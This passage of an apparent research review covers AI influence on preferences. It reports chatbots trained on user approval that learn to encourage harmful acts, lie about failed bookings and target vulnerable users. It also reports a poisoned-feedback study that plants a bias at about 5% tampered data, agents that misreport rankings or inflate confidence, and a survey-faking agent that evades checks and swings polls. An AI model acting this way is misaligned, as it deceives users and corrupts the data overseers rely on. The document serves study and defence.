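| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

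The recommender that planned ahead got about a third more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations had no value to users when judged by their initial tastes. Adding the penalty made the recommendations valuable by those tastes, but engagement fell by 30%, to below the short-sighted recommender's level. The researchers call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might not accept it.

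A real company can't see its users' tastes, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of recommendations and choices. A penalized recommender trained on this model's predictions did almost as well, with scores of 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. But the model overestimated the sum of the three scores for the unpenalized recommender, predicting 8.91 when the true total was 6.33.

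The experiment shows that the incentive can work as the theory predicts. It can't show how often real recommenders act on that incentive, because the researchers chose a setting in which a recommender would gain by changing people's tastes.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings and repeated the process. They used four settings:

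- Users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. It learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. The chatbot learned to tell them it had worked.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

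Only the third setting closely matches the news app. The simulated users enjoyed the harmful activity once they had tried it and then rated the chatbot more highly, so the chatbot gained by changing what they did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot mostly told users what they already wanted to hear, and in the booking setting it deceived them about the facts.

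In the paper's therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and gave them such encouragement, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. Treating all users this way would have lost it more approval from the 98% than it gained from the 2%, but telling users apart let it avoid that loss. The descriptions hinted that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the result held when the researchers removed these hints.

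Such targeting is hard to detect. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed in most cases, and they didn't change at all when 2% of users were susceptible. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

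Paid labelers are less exposed to this kind of targeting than users of a chatbot with memory, because a model usually has no information about the labeler who will judge its reply, while the chatbot has a lot of information about its user.

Some evidence comes from real users, though it does not show what training does to them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead the user to hand over moral judgments or act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs, which was the most common severe problem. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than usual.

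A developer who trained on those ratings would therefore reward such conversations. But the ratings came from people who chose to give them, and the researchers could seldom see whether anyone's beliefs or values had changed.

### When a model's replies bias its own training data

A model can also affect what developers infer about people's preferences without changing those preferences. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, demonstrated this with a model they had trained to write good replies containing the word "AI" and worse replies without it. The model did this mainly when a prompt contained "can you". GPT-4.1, standing in for human labelers, ranked four replies to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best reply with the worst.

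In the pairs GPT-4.1 judged, only the winning reply contained "AI" 41.21% of the time, and only the losing reply did 0.12% of the time. The figures for human raters were similar, at 36.05% and 1.31%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it chose the reply without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two replies had similar content. But a comparison records only which reply won, not why, so the reward model learned to favor the word. It scored the reply containing "AI" higher in 76.9% of closely matched pairs.

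After RLHF, the share of replies containing "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100%. Picking the best of 16 replies, with no further training, raised the share from 20% to 60%. The same method also amplified nine more worrying biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and Coca-Cola, and a concern for the model's own survival.

Further experiments separated two causes of the growing bias. One is a biased reward model. Two models whose replies showed no link between quality and the word "AI" used the word more after training on the tampered comparisons, from 10.0% to 21.4% of replies in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The other cause is a link between quality and the word in the model's own replies. Four outside reward models that preferred replies without "AI" still selected replies containing it, because those replies were better. This agrees with the theorem that training increases a trait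 when replies that have it score higher. When the researchers made replies with and without the word equally good, the bias did not grow.

Dana's comparisons had the same flaw when every long reply she saw contained a warning and no short one did. Better-chosen comparisons would help here too, but a developer has to suspect a trait before testing for it. Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features. With one, the bias reached 100%. With the other two, it reached 59% and 67%, but the models trained with them beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons, compared with over 90% for the first. A method for detecting tampering from the model's internal data had a false positive rate of 56%.

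The researchers built the link between quality and bias themselves and leave open whether ordinary training produces one. Such a link could arise by accident, for instance if a model's most polished training examples came from advertising. Someone with access to the training data could also plant it, and a small amount of tampered data might be enough. When the researchers mixed tampered comparisons into an ordinary dataset, the bias grew once those comparisons made up 5% of the data.

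### Which influence is legitimate?

Information and advice change preferences too, and people often seek them out for that reason. In the survey reported in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that pushes a position, mostly because they wanted to decide for themselves or feared bias. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers should ideally follow legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences and may want to ignore illegitimate ones, which requires knowing what caused the change.

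A good standard should reject the news app's leading question but accept a useful warning. For example, Dana asks for a particular painkiller, then wants a different one after an assistant correctly warns her that it could cause bleeding if she takes it with her other medicine.

**The person's earlier view** rules out the leading question, since the result scores only 0.4 by users' original preference. It also seems to rule out the warning if the system recorded that Dana wants this painkiller, but if it recorded that she wants safe pain relief, the warning helps her get it. Carroll and colleagues think a change in beliefs generally shouldn't count as a change in preferences, and suggest that a system could judge outcomes as the person would if their beliefs were correct. This would justify the warning but not the jogging, since Bob may know all the facts about jogging and still dislike it.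 There is more reason to use the earlier view when the person expected to change. If someone asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for fast food, she expects to crave it later and wants the assistant to refuse anyway.

Judging influence by **the person's later view** would permit the warning, but it would also permit the leading question, because the converts enjoy their videos. Later approval is weak evidence if the influence produced it. Later regret is more informative, because it appears despite the influence. Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted sending personal messages that Claude wrote for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A developer could treat regret as a reason to stop without assuming that influence is acceptable whenever users don't regret it.

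**Endorsement on reflection** is a test of whether people accept the change once they understand how it happened. The app could tell the converts about its leading question, show them some good articles again and ask which feed they want to keep. Those who choose videos have a better claim to have changed their minds. But whoever runs this exercise can also ask leading questions. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a version that judges everything by the person's final preferences, so it would handle Bob's case poorly. The paper adds a separate rule that a system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. That rule would exclude many conspiracy theories but not the leading question, which makes no false claim.

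**A cap on drift** avoids judging individual changes. Kanwal and Tran call theirs "bounded influence". At each step t, it measures the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline, such as no intervention:

gap(t) = distance(expected preferences with the system, expected preferences under the baseline)

No single gap may exceed a limit δ, and their total may not exceed a budget B. Suppose the news app records a preference for articles as 0 and a preference for videos as 1. The leading question converts half of the users it reaches, creating a gap of 0.5. If δ is 0.1, the app can still ask one user in five. Measured satisfaction then rises from 0.6 to 0.63, while value measured by the original preference falls to 0.56. The cap reduces the harm, but the app still gains by changing preferences as much as the cap allows.

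Dana's warning could break the same limit, because it changes her choice completely. A lasting change also counts again at every step, so a gap of 0.1 that persists for ten sessions uses 1.0 of the budget. Something useful that a person learns once and remembers could therefore use more of the budget than a passing manipulation. If preferences are positions on a scale, a system can also avoid using any of its budget by being equally likely to push someone to either extreme. This leaves the expected position unchanged, much as the chess player's button leaves the average reward function unchanged.

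The choice of baseline also matters. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for an educational system. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence, because it would protect those preferences from change.

Without settling all of this, the news app's developer could remove the reward for leading questions by scoring each feed by the preference users stated before the app tried to change it. The leading question would then score 0.4, less than the neutral one. Users who had really changed their minds would need a way to say so, such as a settings page, but that would make the process riggable again because the app could influence what they entered there.

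## What happens when AI agents give the answers?

A user whose preferences have changed could let an AI assistant update her news app's settings. The app would then learn from the assistant's version of what she wants. AI agents also answer for themselves, for example when a coordinating program asks several of them how confident they are. Some programs pose as people in surveys, often to collect the payment.

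### Agents that submit a person's ranking

Many people submit false rankings under deferred acceptance, the system that assigns Israel's psychology students, even though an honest list is always best. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested whether AI agents do better. In each trial, five agents running on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash applied for five openings, such as jobs or nursery places. Each agent received a true ranking, knew everyone else's, and submitted a list. A list counted as honest if it matched the agent's true ranking.

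The agents lied most under the Boston mechanism, a school admissions rule that makes every acceptance final immediately. Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah apply to three nurseries with one place each. Dana prefers North, then East, then South. Eli ranks North first and has priority there. Farah ranks East first, but Dana has priority over her there. If Dana's agent submits her true ranking, Eli gets North, Farah gets East, and Dana gets South. If the agent ranks East first, Dana gets East. Under deferred acceptance, Farah would lose her place at East when Dana applied, so Dana would get East even with her true ranking.

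Agents that lied under the Boston mechanism mostly got better places than they would have if everyone had been honest. This comparison doesn't show how much each agent gained from its own lie, because other agents were lying too. But it suggests that a family that submits an honest list could lose out to families whose agents lie.

Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) starts from the result of standard deferred acceptance, then cancels claims that keep another applicant out of a place without helping the applicant who made them. Applicants get better places overall, but some can gain by misreporting their preferences.

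| Rule | Strategyproof? | Honest lists from agents | Honest lists from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| EADA | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Choosing in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The figures for people come from earlier experiments, and the experiments on choosing in random order used different instructions. People were more honest under EADA than under deferred acceptance, although of the two only deferred acceptance is strategyproof. Agents were more honest under deferred acceptance, as theory predicts, but their lies under EADA often backfired, even in markets where a profitable lie existed.

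Agents were not always as honest as theory predicts. Under top trading cycles, a strategyproof rule in which applicants trade their priorities, Gemini agents were mostly honest 70% to 90% of the time, less often than under EADA. Agents were also less honest when the researchers described the market as a job market instead of a school or nursery one. Some agents named the rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither. Their honesty may therefore depend partly on having seen well-known rules in training, and they might not be as honest under a new strategyproof rule.

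### Whom does a wrong guess hurt?

These agents started with a complete and correct ranking, which a real user may not be able to supply. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of items, and 20 items make more than a million possible bundles. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) introduces proxies that learn about a bidder's preferences in ordinary language and help answer the auction's questions. The best design reached a nearly efficient result with a fifth as many questions as a classical method.

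Assigning university courses raises the same problem, because students want schedules that fit together. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022) describes a system that models each student's tastes separately. Students can answer extra questions comparing two schedules, and the model predicts how much they would value the others. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) adds language-model proxies and reports better allocations with less effort from students, but calls for careful study before anyone uses such a system.

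If a proxy wrongly decides that Dana loves statistics, it may get her a statistics place that she doesn't want and that another student wants. A strategyproof rule can't prevent this, because under such a rule the proxy's best choice is to submit the ranking it believes is true, even if it is wrong. Dana may also have a reason to mislead the proxy if she knows how it guesses, as she did with the assistant that drew the wrong conclusion from her taste for greetings.

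*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2026) tested six language models as proxies for real voters, using data from three US presidential elections and a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, on which local projects to fund. The models guessed each person's vote from details such as age, politics and priorities. Their guesses matched people's choices well in the US elections but much less well on Aarau's longer ballots. A conventional prediction model did better than all six.

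In Aarau, the proxies' winning projects matched the real winners more closely than their individual ballots matched the real ballots, especially under rules that share the budget in proportion to support. Errors in individual ballots can cancel out. Suppose 60 people want a park and 40 want a library, and the proxies vote the wrong way for ten people in each group. The totals are still 60 and 40, but 20 people have had a vote cast against their wishes.

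Majumdar and colleagues also removed the ballots of people who seemed likely to abstain, such as those with low digital skills, and let proxies vote for them. The proxy votes restored some of the winning projects that had been lost when the ballots were removed. But this benefit depends on the proxies' errors not all leaning the same way. Hoshino and colleagues cite evidence that models imitating people give answers that cluster near the middle and are less accurate for some racial and income groups. Proxies with this flaw would misrepresent people with unusual preferences most often, and adding more proxies would not correct it.

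### Agents that exaggerate their confidence

An agent can also misreport information about itself, such as its confidence. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which six agents search for information and a coordinator selects the two that report the highest confidence. The researchers fixed each agent's search result, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different payoffs.

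| Payoff | Average rise in confidence (0–1 scale) | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Benefit from selection | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit from selection plus a matched scoring rule | 0.070 | 51.6% |

The matched scoring rule rewarded accurate confidence on a scale similar to the benefit from selection. Under such a rule, honesty is the best strategy if the score is the agent's only payoff, but here the agent also gained from selection. Suppose an agent believes its result has a 60% chance of being relevant, and the cutoff is 65%. Reporting 66% lowers its expected score by 0.06² = 0.0036, so the agent gains by lying if the benefit from selection is larger than that. If the benefit is 0.1, an agent gains by exaggerating whenever its true belief is less than about 32 percentage points below the cutoff.

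Zhou and colleagues propose a mechanism with four parts:

1. It subtracts the benefit of selection, so that selection alone is worth nothing.
2. It checks a random sample of results and gives selected agents credit for relevant ones. If it checks one result in ten, it multiplies the credit by ten, which keeps the average the same.
3. It charges each agent for the harm to the others, as VCG does.
4. It adds a scoring rule, also based on the random checks.

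Suppose one place is available, the first agent's true estimate is 60%, and a rival has reported 70%. If the first agent claims 75%, it wins the place. It expects a credit of 0.6 for relevance but loses 0.7 for displacing the rival, and its expected score falls by 0.15² = 0.0225. In total, the lie lowers its expected reward by 0.1225. Under a simpler rule that Craig Boutilier proposed in 2011, which has only the first and last parts of the mechanism, the lie would lower it by only 0.0225. Honesty is best under both rules, but the full mechanism gives a larger penalty for lies that change the selection.

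The researchers tested both rules on agents that could look up the expected payoff of every possible report. Under the full mechanism, 0.8% crossed the cutoff, compared with 2.1% under the simpler rule and 75.3% under the matched scoring rule. But the simpler rule reproduced the honest selection more often, in 92.5% of cases compared with 85.5% for the full mechanism. In simulations where agents slightly misjudged their payoffs, the full mechanism made selection errors 11.2% of the time, compared with 18.6% for the simpler rule.

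Both rules require the platform to know what selection is worth to an agent. When the platform's estimate was off by 5%, the full mechanism reproduced the honest selection 46.5% of the time, and the simpler rule did so about 15% of the time. Neither rule covers agents that collude or that benefit in ways the platform can't see, such as a shopping agent whose owner earns a commission.

The payoffs in these experiments were only numbers in the task description. The agents may have exaggerated because the task made selection their goal, not because they wanted to be selected. Even without any incentive, their reports differed from their initial confidence by 0.185 on average when the researchers asked again.

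### Advisers that reveal the truth

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found more honest behavior. It used a cheap-talk game, in which messages are free and nobody can check them. A sender sees a random number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver wants to match the sender's number, but the sender wants the receiver to pick a number higher than that by a known amount, called the bias.

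In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a strategic sender would reveal to a receiver who also responds strategically. With a bias of 0.12, the sender would reveal at most whether the number is above or below 0.26. The receiver would then pick the middle of the reported range, either 0.13 or 0.63. A sender who sees exactly 0.26 wants the receiver to pick 0.38, halfway between those two picks, so it has no reason to lie about which side the number is on. A sender who tried to reveal more would be tempted to exaggerate, and the receiver would stop believing the details.

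The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with over 39,000 messages. The models typically stated the true number plus their bias, so if the number was 0.50 and the bias 0.12, they would say 0.62. On a scale where 1 means the messages reveal everything, the models scored 0.82 at this bias, compared with 0.18 for the strategic sender. Telling the models to maximize their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

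The message of 0.62 is false, so "reveal" is a better word for this than "tell the truth". A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover 0.50, but one who takes the message literally ends up at 0.62, as the sender wants. The study's receiver was a statistical program fitted to the models' messages, so it corrected the exaggeration automatically.

The models had nothing to gain from being vague with such a receiver. With a bias of 0.12, the sender's average loss is 0.014 if it reveals everything and 0.050 if it reveals only the two ranges. When told how many ranges there should be, the four reasoning models gave a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that their results don't show what these models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

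The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because models exaggerated in both. In the cheap-talk game, the exaggeration was predictable and the receiver corrected for it. Zhou and colleagues' coordinator did not adjust the agents' stated confidence, and its selection changed because agents exaggerated by different amounts. If every agent had added the same 0.2, it would have selected the same two as without exaggeration. A developer who can predict how much each agent exaggerates could correct for it, but an agent that learns of the correction has a reason to exaggerate more.

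### Do models act on the preferences they state?

A model's stated preferences can be very consistent without affecting how hard it works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. A ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted 94% of its further choices on average.

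They then gave the models writing tasks and presented each one as a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either highly or near the bottom. Other AI models judged the entries without seeing the prize. Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement.

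The models could have done better. Urging them to try hard improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, and entries written under that instruction won 76.8% of the time. They also took the prize into account. When it would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated cause. They may have learned in training to avoid helping harmful causes but not to work harder for one country than another. They may also not have believed the sponsor existed.

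In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared models' stated preferences with their strategic choices. They used 15 standard tests to measure how much models cared about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The same models then played three games in which these goals conflicted, including one about sharing a limited resource. Preferences from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played. But preferences inferred from play in one game did help predict play in the others, so the models' behavior had some stable pattern that the tests did not capture.

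A developer who wants to know what a model will do should therefore observe it in situations like the ones it will face. Ghafouri and colleagues' standard for people supports the same advice, since it counts an answer as a genuine preference only if it is stable and fits the person's behavior. The models' rankings are stable but, at least for effort, don't fit their behavior. This mismatch also makes it doubtful that a developer could get honest answers by promising a model outcomes it ranks highly, and clear instructions would probably work better.

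Instructions are not perfectly reliable either. Abels and colleagues gave models 24 descriptions of what to value. The models' play broadly reflected these descriptions but departed from them in ways that varied by model and game. An assistant told that Dana cares about fairness might still bargain as if she cared mostly about money.

### Programs that pose as people

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes whole surveys as an invented person. OpenAI's o4-mini model generated the answers, guided by a prompt of about 500 words. The program kept a record of its earlier answers, simulated realistic reading times, and made occasional typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. When a question required a skill few people have, such as writing FORTRAN code, it usually gave a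 "don't know" answer.

A short added instruction made the program favor a political party. The share of its invented people who would vote Republican for president in 2028 was 38% without the instruction, 97% when it favored Republicans, and 1% when it favored Democrats. The program still reported each person's party correctly, so checking the sample's mix of Democrats and Republicans would not have revealed the change.

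A few fake answers can change who leads a close poll. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign and calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers would have changed who was ahead. Moving the result beyond the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97. However, an attacker would also have to create accounts and get the polling company to select them. Polls that choose people by random phone number or address are probably safe.

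Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood claimed more than he had shown. They say a program that can finish a survey when someone gives it the link may still fail to keep up an identity for months on a platform that monitors its members' accounts and devices. They also criticize him for withholding his code. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for surveys, and another used to advise it.

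### How common are fake answers?

The estimated share of survey answers written by programs varies widely between platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, which found that a program had probably written fewer than 1% of about 4,800 answers from 12 companies. The figure was about 16% on a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The study's detector had made no mistakes on 249 test surveys, but Westwood objected that outsiders could not examine it.

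Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide a better baseline in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, because they also tested 211 people in person. They kept the five checks that AI agents often failed and people rarely did, including checks for unusual typing patterns and hidden instructions that only a program would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one check. On the online platforms, the figure ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers in July 2026. Some of these failures may have come from people pasting in text from elsewhere.

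The flagged answers changed the result for a question about whether it is ethical to use AI to complete surveys. Flagged respondents gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for the rest. The Mechanical Turk group's average was 2.33 with the flagged answers and 1.22 without them. The lower average was not significantly different from the in-person group's.

Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that could escape detection. The checks caught every agent whose designer didn't know what the checks were. An agent whose designer knew them and could practice on the survey was never caught, although it did not attempt one of the five checks. Running this agent cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1.

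That cost deters only people who want the dollar, not those who want to change the result. At $6.23 each, the 52 fake answers in Westwood's example would cost about $324, not counting the work of building the agent and getting it into the sample. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, add that the cost of running agents has been falling fast.

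Surveys with open links are easier targets. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an Australian survey whose researchers expected about 60 answers. They received 32 in the first three weeks and 2,334 in the fourth, and suspected that AI had written most of them. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* reports 1.4 fraudulent answers for every valid one in a survey of Californian families. Including the fraudulent answers would have made children's access to specialist care look better than it was. Checking for duplicate internet addresses caught only a tenth of them. These answers may not have come from language models, since simpler programs have filled in surveys for years.

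Real people also use AI to write their answers. In a pilot study on Prolific, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, though some of them may not have been using a chatbot. A labeler who asks a chatbot which reply is better submits the chatbot's preference as their own, and an identity check would not catch this.

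### Keeping programs out

Some agents refuse to take surveys. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a Gemini agent declined all 90 times because the consent form asked for authentic human answers, while Perplexity's agent finished seven of 30 surveys. Refusals offer little protection against someone determined to get around them, since Westwood's prompt made most of the models he tested claim to be human.

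Other checks rely on human abilities. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) describes a test that uses a number visible only because it moves differently from its background. In the paper's tests, 99.5% of people could read the number and none of the AI models could. Newer models may be able to read it. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the checks so that designers can't prepare for them.

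Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect platforms to turn to physical evidence such as video and eye tracking, which is more expensive to fake. But undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry may refuse to take part. The results would then omit their preferences, even if every remaining answer came from a real person.
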